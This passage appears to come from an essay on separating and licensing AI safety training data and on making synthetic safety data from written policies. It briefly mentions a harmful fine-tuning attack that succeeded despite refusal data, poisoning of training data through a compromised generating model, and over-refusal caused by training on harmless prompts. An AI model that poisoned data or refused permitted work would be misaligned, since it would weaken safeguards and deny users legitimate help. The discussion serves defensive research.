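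Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, have a partly similar structure. Their weights are identical, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity classifiers also block some harmless requests, so a company that relies on a filter still needs to check that its system remains useful.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far laboratories already separate their safety data. The system card lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data, along with public web text and public and private datasets, but its description of the mix does not identify which data are used for safety training. It also mentions paid workers who help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Their contributions could contain personal data.

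*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes in more detail how to produce synthetic safety data. Its software starts from a written policy and generates prompts that try to break the policy, with answers that follow it. Asking a language model for unsafe examples doesn't work well, because the results reflect that model's own alignment instead of the chosen policy. Many of the prompts are also harmless, and training on them makes a model refuse too much. Many models' licences also forbid using their outputs to train other models.

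An example with a synthetic answer may still depend on someone else's data. One dataset in *Safety for Whom?* keeps prompts from an earlier collection, SafeChain, and replaces only the answers. The old and new versions share 4,953 identical prompts. If the developer had to stop using SafeChain, it would probably lose those examples too. The developer should therefore record the origins of the prompt and the answer separately, along with the model that generated the text, its licence and any examples the model copied from.

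### What separation leaves exposed

A licence can expire, and a court could order a company to stop using a copyrighted collection, whether or not it contains personal data. A developer can reduce the first risk by buying licences that the owner cannot revoke. Separating the data also makes the remaining risk easier to test, because withdrawals involve a few whole collections. Three collections can be withdrawn in only seven combinations, so the developer can try them all. At $72,000 a run, that would cost about $500,000 for Olmo 3, or $1.5 million with three seeds per combination.

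Poisoning remains a problem because protecting good examples doesn't stop anyone from adding bad ones. The fine-tuning attack by Souly and colleagues worked even though the training data included refusals. Synthetic data can concentrate the risk. If one compromised model or badly written policy produces all 150,000 refusal examples, the fault can affect all of them, far more than any deletion budget in this range would cover. The developer must therefore remain free to delete protected examples itself.

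Separation in post-training also doesn't protect what the model learned in pretraining. Paulo and colleagues discuss the possibility that harmful fine-tuning strengthens an "evil" persona the model picked up earlier. If good behaviour works in a similar way, synthetic refusals may mostly strengthen a helpful and careful persona learned from pretraining text. Developers can protect some of that text too. For example, the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added were synthetic. But most of what a model knows about harm comes from text other people wrote.
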